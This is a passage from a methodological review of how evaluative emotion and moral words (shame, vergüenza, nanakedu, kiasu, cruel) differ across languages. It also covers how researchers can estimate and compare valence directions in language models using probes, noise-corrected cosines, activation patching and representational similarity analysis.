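A second study, with 40 new speakers per language and 11 new stories, gave a similar result. Each story was about a moral lapse, some as minor as giving up on a New Year's resolution to exercise. "Shame" averaged 4.41, *vergüenza* 2.79 and *nanakedu* 2.05, while the guilt words all averaged between 4 and 5. Ratings of shame and guilt were correlated in English (0.60), but only weakly in Spanish (0.16) and not in Malayalam (-0.11).

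*Nanakedu* passed back-translation, the usual check on a translation, even though speakers apply it and its English counterpart to quite different cases. One group of bilinguals translated the English emotion words into Malayalam, and another group, who had not seen the originals, translated them back. The best translations came back as the original English word 80% to 100% of the time.

Kollareth and colleagues wrote the stories in English and had them translated. Many are about the life of an American student, such as a violin recital or a department dinner that runs out of pizza, so typical occasions for *nanakedu* may be missing. Participants also had no word for embarrassment to choose, so some English speakers may have rated the belch high on shame because no other option fit better. Finally, participants judged what the character would feel, whereas a study of thick terms would have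 them judge whether the word describes what he did.

The researchers didn't collect valence ratings of the words, but a third study contains a rough substitute. New participants, 39 per language, rated how similar shame was to other emotions, from 1 (very similar) to 7 (not at all similar). "Shame" and *nanakedu* both scored 6.85 against happiness, while *vergüenza* scored 5.56. So "shame" and *nanakedu* may be equally negative despite applying to different cases, which is the combination hypothesis 1 requires. However, 6.85 is so close to the top of the scale that the ratings could easily have hidden a real difference.

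Another way to compare two words is to ask which features are typical of each. *The Problem of Translation in Cross-Cultural Research on Emotion Concepts* (Hurtado de Mendoza, 2008) describes a study in which Americans freely described shame and Spaniards described *vergüenza*. People from both countries then rated how typical the resulting features were, and the ratings differed significantly for 25 of 29 features. Moral transgression, guilt and regret were among the most typical features of shame but not of *vergüenza*. Blushing, ridicule, shyness and the presence of other people were typical of *vergüenza* but not of shame. This agrees with the results from the stories and suggests scenarios that would distinguish the words, such as a theft that nobody sees.

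Both groups rated "unpleasant" as very typical of their own word. This only hints at shared valence, because participants rated a feature rather than the word itself, and the two words also differ in emotional tone. The same project shows that looking for a single equivalent can be a mistake. Five bilinguals who listed translations of *vergüenza* gave "shame" most often, but also "embarrassment", "disgrace", "shyness" and "bashful". A study that measured overlap with "shame" alone could make *vergüenza* seem harder to translate into English than it is.

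### Disgust, frustration and eight Chinese words

The same method can also show that some translations match. In *The Words for Disgust in English, Korean, and Malayalam Question Its Homogeneity* (2016), 30 native speakers of each language rated their reactions to stories meant to cause anger, fear, sadness or disgust. Their ratings differed significantly between languages for disgust, but not for the other three emotions. English speakers used "disgust" for bad tastes, sources of infection, blood, sex and moral violations, while the Korean and Malayalam words covered less. If a narrower word applied to 10 cases and "disgust" applied to those and 15 more, the overlap score would be only 10/25 = 0.4, even though "disgust" covered every case of the narrower word. That is close to the score in the invented example above, where each term had cases of its own. Researchers should therefore also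 report what share of each word's cases the other word covers.

Starting from the less familiar language gives a fairer sample of cases. In *Social-functional characteristics of Chinese terms translated as "shame" or "guilt"*, Liu and Giner-Sorolla (2023) had 40 Chinese speakers describe the circumstances in which eight Chinese words typically apply, such as whether the fault was moral and whether other people knew of it. They used the answers to write one scenario for each word. Another 85 Chinese speakers then rated from 1 to 8 how likely they would be to feel each of the eight emotions in these scenarios, and 83 British participants did the same for embarrassment, shame and guilt.

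British participants chose guilt over shame for the *nei jiu* and *kui jiu* scenarios, which involve privately hurting someone close. This matches the dictionary translations. Dictionaries also give "shame" for *can kui*, but for its scenario, showing oneself to be incompetent in private, British participants rated embarrassment and shame above guilt without clearly favoring one over the other.

The Chinese results suggest that vague scenarios do a poor job of separating similar words. Only one of the eight words, *bu hao yi si*, scored clearly higher than all the others in its own scenario, and in five scenarios every word averaged between 6 and 8. Liu and Giner-Sorolla suggest that people use such words loosely and that the scenarios exaggerated some of the differences between them. The scenarios' wording probably contributed too. One says little more than that you have done something inappropriate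 in private that hurts a family member or close friend, so readers can imagine an incident that suits almost any of the words. Describing a particular act would limit what they can imagine.

Words with a common origin can differ in meaning across languages. In Soriano and Ogarkova's *The meaning of 'frustration' across languages* (2025), speakers of English, Spanish, French and German read five situations likely to cause anger and named, in their own words, the emotions they would feel. English speakers mentioned frustration about as often as being angry, while the other groups mentioned their version of the word much less often than their main word for anger. The study had only 11 to 17 participants per language, but in a larger survey, where speakers rated anger words on 95 features, English "frustration" was also among the typical anger words. The Spanish, French and German versions were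 more closely associated with feeling weak and wanting to withdraw.

Free naming is useful because participants may come up with a word the researcher hadn't considered. It can't replace yes-or-no judgments, since someone who says "angry" might also have accepted "frustrated".

People can name things differently and still see them the same way. Malt and colleagues found in 1999 that speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese grouped household containers differently when naming them, but largely agreed on which containers were alike. Similarly, two groups of speakers might agree on how bad each incident was but differ on which incidents share an evaluative word.

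### Who the raters are and how they use the scale

Bilinguals can judge both words on the same scale, but words in a second language may carry less feeling for them. In *Mood Induction Differently Affects Early Neural Correlates of Evaluative Word Processing*, German speakers sorted German and English words into positive, neutral and negative. They put considerably more of the German words into the expected category. They also chose "negative" much more often than "neutral" for German words, but there was no significant difference between the two for English words. A bilingual might therefore rate a gap word as more strongly evaluative than its English equivalent only because the gap word is in their first language. Bilinguals may also apply the boundaries of one word to the other. The main judgments should come from people rating words in their first language, with bilinguals as a check.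 Ideally, the bilinguals would include native speakers of each language.

The meaning of a word can also vary by region within one language. Soriano and Ogarkova cite research showing that the Italian word for pride, *orgoglio*, differs in meaning between northern and southern Italy, and that the Portuguese words for pride and anger differ between Portugal and Brazil. Kollareth and colleagues recruited each language group at a single university, so their results for *vergüenza* come from students in Madrid and may not hold in Mexico City. If speakers of one language disagree about a word, the researcher should check whether they agree more within each region, because averaging two regional meanings would produce an extension that matches neither region's usage.

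Groups can also use the same rating scale differently. One may avoid the ends of the scale or give higher numbers throughout. Soriano and Ogarkova dealt with the higher numbers by subtracting each language's average rating from its scores. This works only if the languages' word lists have a similar balance of praise and blame. If one list contains ten insults and the other contains five insults and five compliments, subtracting the averages will make the insults on the first list look nearly neutral. Researchers can't fully confirm the balance without already knowing how ratings compare across languages.

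The test can usually rely on how speakers rank a word against others in their own language, without exact comparisons between scales. For example, speakers could be asked whether *kiasu* is milder than their ordinary words for "greedy" and "cowardly". A probe fitted to English should then place the words in the same order.

### Can a speaker take back the evaluation?

Scenarios show where a word applies, but not whether using it commits a speaker to praise or blame. Philosophers approach this question with the cancellability test, in which they check whether someone can use the word and then withdraw the evaluation, as in "What she did was cruel, but it wasn't bad." If that sounds like a contradiction, the condemnation seems to be part of the word's meaning. If it sounds fine, the condemnation is only something listeners normally infer.

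Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, ran the test on English speakers and analyzed responses from 779 of them. For example, participants read a speaker's statement that Amy's behavior was rude, "but by that I am not saying something negative" about it, and rated from 1 to 9 whether the speaker had contradicted herself. The study covered six negative thick terms, including "cruel" and "selfish", and six positive ones, including "honest" and "generous". Some participants rated sentences about Amy's character instead of her behavior.

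Two other kinds of sentence served as comparisons. Calling something a couch while not saying that it is furniture should be a contradiction, and such sentences averaged 7.33. Saying that Zoe ate some of the cookies, but not meaning that she left any, should be acceptable, because "some" only suggests that cookies remain. Such sentences averaged 3.04. The negative thick terms scored 7.29 for behavior and 7.21 for character, almost the same as the contradictions. The positive ones scored 5.98 and 6.22, lower but far above the acceptable sentences.

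In all six pairs of opposites, the negative term was harder to take back than the positive one. For example, "cruel" behavior scored 8.05, while "honest" behavior scored 5.12. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people can easily think of honesty that does harm, such as a tactless remark, but can hardly think of cruelty that is good. Participants took slightly longer over the positive terms, as they might if they were looking for exceptions. However, the difference also appeared for character, where a single tactless remark should matter less.

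Their other explanation is social: condemnation can damage someone's reputation, so listeners may be less willing to let a speaker withdraw it. Their earlier conference paper, *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020), favored this explanation after three follow-up studies, but in 2021 they called it plausible and said there was no evidence for or against it. The effect doesn't seem to depend on a word's descriptive content, since *The polarity effect of evaluative language* (Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter, 2022) also found it for thin terms such as "good" and "bad".

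The 2026 study of English, Dutch and Italian, *Thickness is more than affective valence*, found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms, so the effect may depend on the choice of words or tasks. Until that is clear, it is safer to compare negative gap words with negative translatable words, and positive with positive. If a test compared *kiasu* with "honest", a difference between blame and praise could look like a difference between gap words and translatable ones.

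The study's main result is that thick terms behave differently from descriptive words of matched valence. In addition to the cancellability test, the researchers used a task in which people fill in a missing word and records of which words people associate with each other. Moral thick terms did not differ reliably from thick terms for taste or intelligence, such as "tasty" and "smart".

An earlier conference paper, *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022), found that a word's valence helps predict how easily speakers can cancel its evaluation, as do the words that tend to appear near it in large text collections. But if people treat two words differently even when their valence is the same, a direction that tracks valence can't capture everything that makes a word evaluative. Two languages could share that direction and still differ in how firmly their words commit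 a speaker to praise or blame.

The cancellability test would therefore be a useful addition to ratings and scenarios for gap words. Singaporeans could judge whether someone who calls an act *kiasu* contradicts themselves by denying that they are criticizing it. They might find this less contradictory than the same denial with "selfish", because some Singaporeans credit the attitude with helping the country advance. Each language would need its own versions of the couch and cookie sentences, because speakers of different languages may have different standards for what counts as a contradiction.

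Even a very high score wouldn't show that evaluation and description are separate parts of the word's meaning. As Willemsen and Reuter point out, inseparabilists can accept such a result too, because an evaluation fused with the description would be just as hard to take back.

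## Finding a valence direction in each language and comparing the directions

Native speakers' ratings measure how positive or negative a word is for people. To find out whether a model represents valence the same way in two languages, a researcher has to estimate the valence direction (v_L in the working equation) separately in each language and compare the two directions. All three common ways of estimating it can also pick up other properties that vary with valence.

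### Three ways to estimate a direction

The simplest way to find a valence direction is to average the hidden states of positive words, do the same for negative words, and subtract the second average from the first. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, applied this difference of means to sentences, counting a sentence as positive or negative if its human rating was at least one standard deviation above or below the average. The method works when everything unrelated to sentiment averages out, which won't happen if the positive and negative examples differ in subject.

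The four words about money show how large the error can be. Their first number was valence and their second was how little the person spends. One language's list might have three positive words like "generous" (1, -1) for every one like "thrifty" (1, 1), and three negative words like "stingy" (-1, 1) for every one like "extravagant" (-1, -1). The positive words then average (1, -0.5) and the negative words average (-1, 0.5). The difference between these averages is (2, -1), which is about 27 degrees away from pure valence. If another language's list has the opposite imbalance, its difference will be (2, 1). The cosine between the two differences is only 0.6, although valence is the first number in both languages.

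Another way is to fit a linear probe by regression on human ratings. This uses the whole scale, so "cruel" can count for more than "tactless". It can also separate features that the difference of means mixes. In the unbalanced list above, the few words like "thrifty" and "extravagant" are enough for an ordinary regression to put all the weight on the first number. But a hidden state may have 4,000 numbers and the list only 200 words, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the ratings perfectly. Researchers usually choose among them by penalizing large weights, but a heavy penalty mixes the features again. If half the words are rated +1 and half -1, the fitted direction turns toward the difference of means as the penalty grows.

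Regression weights can also point away from the valence direction because they cancel noise. If the first number in a hidden state is valence plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone, subtracting the second from the first gives valence exactly, so the regression will find the weights (1, -1). But a change in valence moves the hidden state only along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. Two languages with the same valence direction but different noise could therefore have quite different weights.

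The last method finds the direction without using valence ratings. The researcher averages hidden states over many texts about each of several emotions, which gives one point per emotion, and then finds the line along which the points are most spread out, called the first principal component. This line often tracks valence, but it can track anything that strongly distinguishes the chosen emotions. For example, if they are mostly mild and intense forms of anger and fear, the line might track intensity. The texts also describe how somebody feels, so the direction represents pleasantness rather than praise. For thick terms, either of the other two methods makes more sense, with ratings of approval and disapproval.

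All three methods treat valence as a straight line, which Lyngbaek and colleagues found to be only roughly true. In their data, neutral sentences lay to one side of the line from negative to positive, so the data formed a curve. The direction from blame to neutral therefore differs somewhat from the direction from neutral to praise. If an English list contrasts insults with neutral words and a Korean list contrasts compliments with neutral words, the fitted directions will differ for that reason alone. The curve could also affect mildly negative words such as *kiasu* more than strong ones such as "cruel".

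### Valence within a single language

The best-known use of emotion averages is in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, and averaged the model's hidden states for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all emotions and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. The first principal component accounted for 26% of the variation among the emotions and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also had human ratings, position along this component correlated with valence at 0.81, so about a third of the variation in position had no linear relation to valence (r² = 0.66). The result did not surprise the researchers, who expected that even a simple embedding of the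 emotion words might show a similar structure.

Other researchers have found similar results in open models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports peak correlations of 0.76 for Apertus-8B and 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B, using only nine stories per emotion. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found correlations between 0.71 and 0.78 in six versions of Gemma 2. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found the same kind of component in a Gemma model without instruction training, where it accounted for almost 27% of the variation.

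However, the valence direction is less stable than these correlations suggest. In Apertus-8B, the correlation with valence was near zero through the first half of the layers and passed 0.60 about two-thirds of the way through. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked by layer 16 of 42 and then fell sharply. When Apertus-8B processed its own stories, the valence directions from any two layers had a cosine similarity of at most 0.49. The direction also depended on which of the two models had written the stories.

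A comparison of English and Spanish should use the same layer and similar texts for both. It should also measure how much the English direction changes when only the English texts change. If two sets of English stories give directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5, a cosine of 0.5 between English and Spanish is no evidence of a difference between the languages.

### Fitting on translation pairs, testing on gap words

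For a translation-pair probe, the researcher fits the probe on words of one language and tests it on their translations in another. With English and Spanish, the steps would be as follows:

1. Put every word into an equivalent sentence, record its hidden state at the same layer, and subtract the average for its language.
2. Divide the concepts, rather than the individual words, into a training set and a test set.
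3. Fit a probe on the English words for the training concepts, using ratings from English speakers.
4. Apply the probe to the Spanish words for the test concepts, and compare its predictions with ratings from Spanish speakers.
5. Apply the same probe, without refitting it, to Spanish words that have no English equivalent.

Subtracting each language's average in the first step keeps a difference between languages from looking like a difference in valence. In the earlier two-dimensional example, English words centered on (5, 1) and Hokkien words on (-4, 2), and the first number carried valence. Without the subtraction, a Hokkien word of strong praise, with a valence of +2, would land at -2, well below "cruel" at 3. A classifier fitted to English would then label nearly every Hokkien word negative, so its label for *kiasu* would seem correct whether or not it reflected the word's valence. The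 averages should come from the close translation pairs, because a list with more insults in one language would make that language's average more negative.

Dividing the list by concept prevents the probe from succeeding just by matching a test word to a translation or synonym in the training set. If "brave" is in the training set and *valiente* in the test set, the probe may get *valiente* right only because its hidden state is close to that of "brave", without having found anything general about praise. "Courageous" should go into the same set as "brave" for the same reason. The nearest equivalents of gap words should also be kept out of the training set. Otherwise, a model that treats *kiasu* as another word for "greedy" would pass the test because the probe had already learned the rating of "greedy". A harder version of the test holds out a whole subject, such as danger, which also tests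 hypothesis 4.

Suppose that predictions from an English probe correlate with human ratings at 0.75 for new English words, 0.70 for the Spanish translations and 0.68 for the Spanish gap words. The correlation falls by 0.05 when the language changes, and by only another 0.02 when the words also lack a translation. That would fit hypothesis 1, or hypothesis 2 if the gap words also had near-synonyms in the model. Correlations of 0.75, 0.30 and 0.30 would point toward hypothesis 3.

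If the first probe does badly only on the gap words, a second probe fitted on ordinary Spanish words is worth testing on the same gap words. If that probe also fails, the change of language can't be the cause. The model may not have learned the words, or valence may combine with their unusual descriptive meanings in a way neither probe captures.

A small number of gap words limits what this comparison can show. The study by Jung and colleagues had 19 Korean gap words, and with a sample that size, a correlation of 0.68 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.87. The true correlation for gap words could be higher than the correlation for translatable words, or much lower.

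Transfer of this kind can work well for whole sentences. Lyngbaek and colleagues estimated a direction from English letters, blogs, news and other texts, then used it to score literature in English and Danish, including Danish hymns from as early as 1798. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human ratings, compared with 0.66 for scores from a direction estimated from the literature itself. They used an embedding model optimized for judging sentence similarity in many languages, which may have made the transfer easier. They note that English and Danish are related, so the result may not extend to more distant languages.

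### Good predictions and similar directions are different results

A probe can transfer perfectly even when the directions for the two languages look unrelated. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state both equal valence in English and Spanish. One fitting procedure might put all of the English probe's weight on the first number, giving (1, 0), and another might put all of the Spanish probe's weight on the second, giving (0, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0, but each predicts valence perfectly in both languages. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers and a lot of this redundancy, so a low cosine between two sets of regression weights is weak evidence for hypothesis 3.

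A high cosine between two directions also doesn't guarantee that a probe will work. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31) have a cosine of 0.95. Suppose the first coordinate represents valence, and the second is unrelated to valence but has ten times the standard deviation. The second coordinate will then dominate predictions made with the second direction, and their correlation with valence will be only about 0.29.

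Researchers should report both measures. Predictions on new words show whether one probe can recover valence in both languages. The cosine shows whether the estimated directions agree, but its meaning depends on the estimation method. A stricter check, covered in a later section, removes the English direction from Spanish hidden states to see whether this also removes Spanish valence information.

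### Correcting a cosine for noise

Any estimate from a limited number of words contains noise, which lowers the cosine between two languages even if their true directions are identical. To correct for this, a researcher needs a reliability for each language, which is the cosine between two estimates made in the same way from different words of that language. The correction is:

true cosine = observed cosine / √(rel1 × rel2)

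For example, suppose the English and Spanish directions have an observed cosine of 0.68, with reliabilities of 0.90 for English and 0.80 for Spanish:

0.68 / √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.68 / 0.85 = 0.80

The denominator, 0.85, is the noise ceiling, which is about the cosine the researcher could expect to observe if the two languages shared exactly the same direction.

The formula works because random noise in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the valence direction and to the noise in the other estimate. The noise therefore hardly changes the dot product in the cosine formula, but it makes both estimates longer, which lowers the cosine. When two English estimates are compared, each lowers the cosine by the same factor, so that factor is the square root of the English reliability, and the Spanish factor is found the same way.

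The usual way to measure reliability is to split a language's word list in half, estimate a direction from each half, and take the cosine r between the two directions. This cosine underestimates the reliability of the full list's direction because each half has fewer words. The standard adjustment is 2r/(1 + r). Cosines of 0.82 and 0.67 would give the reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80 in the example.

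None of this corrects for a badly chosen list. If the researcher kept adding words of the same kind to the two unbalanced lists about money, the reliabilities would approach 1, but the directions would still be (2, -1) and (2, 1), with a cosine of 0.6. Translation pairs can make the cosine too high instead. If the English and Spanish lists contain the same concepts, and both have too many words about generosity, both directions will tilt the same way.

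One remedy is to divide the concepts into two random halves and estimate the English direction from one half and the Spanish direction from the other. Researchers can then compare the cosine between these directions with the cosine between two English directions, one from each half. If the English–Spanish cosine is about as high, changing the language has made no visible difference.

Low reliabilities make the correction almost useless. An observed cosine of 0.16 is corrected to 0.80 if both reliabilities are 0.20, but only to 0.18 if both are 0.90.

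### Ratings in Polish, English and French

Researchers have studied evaluative directions in multilingual models since at least 2022. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?*, Hämmerl and colleagues ran initial experiments on the multilingual model XLM-R. They found that it captured moral norms, but they did not settle how far those norms differed between languages.

Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, compared valence directions from separate human ratings in English, Polish and French. They used word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text. After matching the rating lists to the embeddings, they had 13,541 English words, 3,584 Polish words and 993 French words. Predicted valence correlated with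 the actual ratings at 0.73 or 0.74 in all three languages. They ran the same analysis for arousal and, in English and Polish, for dominance, which covers feelings of control.

The comparison across languages used a simplified regression that weights each number in the embedding based only on that number's relationship to the ratings. This method is easy to reproduce, but like the difference of means, it can't discount a descriptive feature that correlates with valence.

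Sikora and colleagues tested the cosine between two languages' directions in two ways. To test it against 0, they shuffled the ratings among the words within each language, refitted both directions and computed the new cosine. They repeated this 1,000 times to estimate what cosines arise by chance, since shuffling breaks the link between words and ratings. The actual cosine was above chance for every pair of languages and every kind of rating (p < 0.001).

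The test against a cosine of 1 pooled the words of two languages, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and fitted a direction to each group. Both groups contain words from both languages, so any disagreement between their directions comes from noise, and their level of agreement works much like a noise ceiling. If the directions for the real languages agree less than those for the mixed groups, noise alone is not a good explanation.

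The 95% confidence intervals for the cosines were:

| Pair | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| English–French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish–French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | no French ratings |

Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared across the three languages. The cosines are high, but valence has a clearly higher cosine than arousal only for English and Polish. The intervals for valence and arousal overlap for English and French and are almost identical for Polish and French, so these two comparisons give no good reason to think that valence is more widely shared than arousal.

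The French list is also much smaller than the others, which lowers every cosine that involves French. Under the correction formula, reliabilities of 0.94 for English, 0.82 for Polish and 0.60 for French, which fall in the same order as the list sizes, would produce cosines of 0.88 for English and Polish, 0.75 for English and French, and 0.70 for Polish and French, even if the true directions were identical. These reliabilities are invented to match the midpoints of the three valence intervals. The test against a cosine of 1 is meant to rule out this kind of explanation, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it can't distinguish a difference between languages from a difference between word lists. A fairer comparison would cut the English and Polish lists to about 990 words each and match all three lists for subject.

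The confidence intervals can't show whether the true cosine is 1, because the researchers calculated them on a scale that keeps them below 1. They note that resampling noise biases repeated estimates downward, so they centered each interval on the observed cosine. But the observed cosine also contains sampling noise, which the intervals don't correct for.

Sikora and colleagues also looked for the words closest to the difference between two directions. For valence in English and Polish, words about talent and education leaned toward Polish, while words about accusation, evidence and causes leaned toward English. Other clusters contained Polish place names, or words such as "unblocked" and "indeffed" that look like Wikipedia moderators' jargon. Québécois surnames appeared in comparisons with French. They treat many of these as artifacts of the texts used to train the embeddings, and describe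 the valence clusters as weaker and harder to interpret than those for arousal and dominance.

The comparison is also complicated by the embeddings having already been aligned. Separate embeddings for each language have no common coordinates, so the method needs a rotation that brings known translations close together. If pairs like "good" and *bon* help to determine that rotation, they also help to bring the valence directions together. Alignment doesn't guarantee that the directions will agree, because a rotation leaves all the angles within a language unchanged. It can bring two valence directions together, along with the rest of the vocabulary, only if valence has a similar place among the other words in both languages. But the cosine is weaker evidence than it would be from the hidden states of one multilingual model, which needs no such rotation. The researchers warn that alignment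 errors may be especially large for words without close translations, which are the gap words.

### Why other studies report cosines from 0.16 to 0.96

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* found much lower cosines of 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and 0.16 for English and French. All three come from the first principal component of only nine averages, one for each of eight emotions and a neutral state. To compute each average, the researchers wrote one short story, such as a driver cutting you off in traffic for anger, had a language model produce 50 paraphrases of it, and averaged the hidden states at the last token. The component accounted for 41% to 58% of the variation among the nine averages, depending on the model.

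With so few points, the direction of greatest variation could easily change between languages. Suppose that valence accounts for 45% of the variation in English and intensity for 40%, while in French the figures are reversed. The first principal component will be valence in English and intensity in French, and the cosine between them may be near 0 even if the languages share both directions exactly. A method that uses ratings avoids this problem because it fits a direction to valence specifically. The cosines of 0.47 and 0.16 are therefore compatible with a shared valence direction, but they don't support one.

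In the same study, the results depended heavily on the choice of model. The researchers translated the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian and used the resulting directions to sort English film reviews into positive and negative. With Qwen3-4B, which they describe as centered on English, the directions did no better than chance. With mT0-base, a smaller multilingual model, all three did better than the direction from the English stories. Directions from three very different languages therefore predicted sentiment in English, even though the cosines between the English, Spanish and French directions were modest. Because the results differed so much between models, a poor result in one model is not enough to draw a conclusion about the languages. A later section describes a study of 31 languages that relates such directions to each language's share of the training data.

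At the other extreme, *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 between "function vectors" for English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian in Qwen3-8B, and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. To make each vector, the researchers gave a model prompts containing five sentences labeled with emotions, and averaged the output of the parts of the model most important for picking up a task from examples. Adding the vector to the hidden states of a new prompt makes the model more likely to carry out the same task, even if the prompt contains no examples.

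A function vector represents the task of naming an emotion, whatever the emotion is. In one example, the prompt offered names of colors as distracting labels, and the model answered "yellow" for a sentence about someone whose heart dropped. With the vector added, it answered "fear". On English sentences with such distracting labels, vectors made from Spanish examples raised the score from 0.6 to 50.2 out of 100, so the task transfers between languages. But each vector is averaged over prompts that include both happy and unhappy sentences, which removes most of the difference between good and bad.

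The cosines are also high because a function vector is an average with no baseline subtracted, so whatever all the prompts have in common raises the cosine. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their common part, (10, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. A valence direction is always a difference of some kind, and cosines between valence directions will tend to be lower for that reason alone.

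The three sets of cosines therefore measure different things. Sikora and colleagues measured agreement about word ratings in aligned embeddings, the study with nine stories measured agreement about the main contrast among a few emotions, and Xue and colleagues measured agreement about a task. Only Sikora and colleagues used human valence ratings to find the direction in each language, and they covered three European languages and did not specifically test gap words.

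### Shared emotion features in English and Chinese

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, tested transfer between two less closely related languages, English and Chinese. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A feature is often easier to interpret than a single number in the hidden state. In each language, they collected words that people associate with each of 26 emotions, such as "joyful" for joy, and recorded which features of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 those words activated.

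They then predicted human ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features from both the English and Chinese emotion sets did about as well as all of the model's features together. Features outside both sets did worse. Predictions were more accurate within a language than across languages, and more accurate for valence than for arousal. This held in both models and at several layers.

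The loss between languages is consistent with a valence representation that is largely but not completely shared. It would also appear if English and Chinese raters disagreed about some words, or if the model was worse at Chinese than English. Many features could also be shared by chance. In one setup for Gemma 2, the English set had 8,249 features and the Chinese set 7,947, each about half of the roughly 16,000 available, so about 4,000 would overlap by chance. The features outside both sets are a weak comparison because none of the emotion words had activated them, and they may respond little to single words of any kind.

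The study also doesn't compare directions. Its predictions come from sets of decision trees, which can use a feature differently for different words. The trees could therefore predict well under hypothesis 4, with no single valence direction. *Emotions Where Art Thou* comes somewhat closer by finding a small set of directions for emotion that generalizes to eight datasets in five languages. But two languages can share such a set and still have different valence directions within it, just as two lines on the same sheet of paper can be perpendicular.

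### Moving a concept from one language to another

Everything so far concerns what a researcher can read from hidden states, but a model might contain valence information in a shared form without using it. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one prompt into another, to test whether models use shared representations of concepts.

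Each prompt gave the model five translations of single words and then a sixth word to translate. For example, one prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". In Llama 2 7B, the researchers copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the last position of the second, one layer at a time. When they did this at an early layer, the model still output the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it output the Italian word for "lemon", and at later layers the Italian word for "book". The model apparently determines the output language before the concept, which suggests that it represents the two separately.

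In the main experiment, the researchers took the hidden states at the word to be translated, averaged them over five prompts that contained the same concept but used different language pairs, and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the correct Chinese word with a higher probability than when the hidden states came from a single language pair. If "book" had a different representation in every language, the average should have been a useless mixture. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages did not produce this improvement. The main result also held in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. The models could also write a definition of the concept from the average alone.

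This is good evidence that models use content common to several languages. In the working equation, averaging over languages blurs the language average m_L but leaves the rest of the word's representation intact, as long as v_L and B_L are similar across languages. Averaging doesn't separate valence from description, though, and words such as "book" and "lemon" have almost no valence to test. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they used only very simple concepts and did not study language-specific ones such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, a feeling of solitude and connection to nature when alone in the woods.

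The averaging experiment would not work for a gap word that exists in only one language, but the definition experiment could. A researcher could copy the hidden states for *kiasu* into a prompt that asks for an English definition, then have Singaporeans judge whether the answer covers both the gift line and the food-court table. An answer that meant only "greedy" would support hypothesis 2.

The same setup could also test the valence direction. Before asking for the definition, the researcher could shift the hidden states for *kiasu* toward praise along a direction estimated only from English words. Under hypothesis 1, the model should then describe someone admirable who never lets an opportunity pass. If the definition became positive but no longer involved missing out, that would suggest that the direction encodes descriptive meaning as well as valence.

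## Comparing patterns of similarity among words across languages

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two languages without first finding a valence direction in either. A researcher finds which English words are close to "cruel" in the model, then checks whether the Spanish word for "cruel" is close to their translations. These similarities depend on the words' descriptive content as well as their valence, so RSA can test the claim in hypothesis 1 that no single word in the other language matches a gap word's descriptive content, which valence probes can't test.

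### Building two tables and correlating them

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed the method for neuroscience, where it is hard to say which unit of a computer model corresponds to which measured part of a brain. RSA avoids the problem by comparing only the distances within each system. With 40 English words and their Spanish translations, the steps are:

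1. List the 40 pairs in the same order for both languages.
2. Record each word's hidden state at the same layer and subtract the average for its language.
3. Within each language, compute how dissimilar every two words are, usually as 1 minus their cosine similarity. Forty words make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs.
4. Correlate the 780 English dissimilarities with the 780 Spanish ones.
5. Shuffle the word labels in one language and compute the correlation again. Several thousand repetitions show what correlations arise by chance.

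Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend a rank correlation for step 4, because there is seldom reason to expect distances in two systems to be proportional. The shuffling has to move whole words rather than single dissimilarities, which aren't independent because each word contributes to 39 of the 780. Six words would be too few, since they have only 720 possible orders and the toolbox requires at least 20 items for this test.

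RSA doesn't require the two languages to share a coordinate system. If the Spanish words were arranged exactly like the English ones but rotated by 90 degrees, every distance would stay the same and the tables would correlate perfectly. Researchers can therefore use RSA to compare a model with human similarity ratings, or to compare two models that share no coordinates. But RSA can't test hypothesis 3, because the tables could agree even if the two valence directions were completely different. Only a method that uses the model's own coordinates, such as a translation-pair probe, can reveal that difference.

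### How valence alone can make the tables agree

A list of ten words of praise and ten of blame has 190 pairs, 100 of which combine praise with blame. If the model places words of opposite valence farther apart in both languages, the two languages' similarity tables will agree somewhat even if the words are otherwise arranged at random. When valence accounts for half of the variation in each table and the other half is random, the tables correlate at 0.50.

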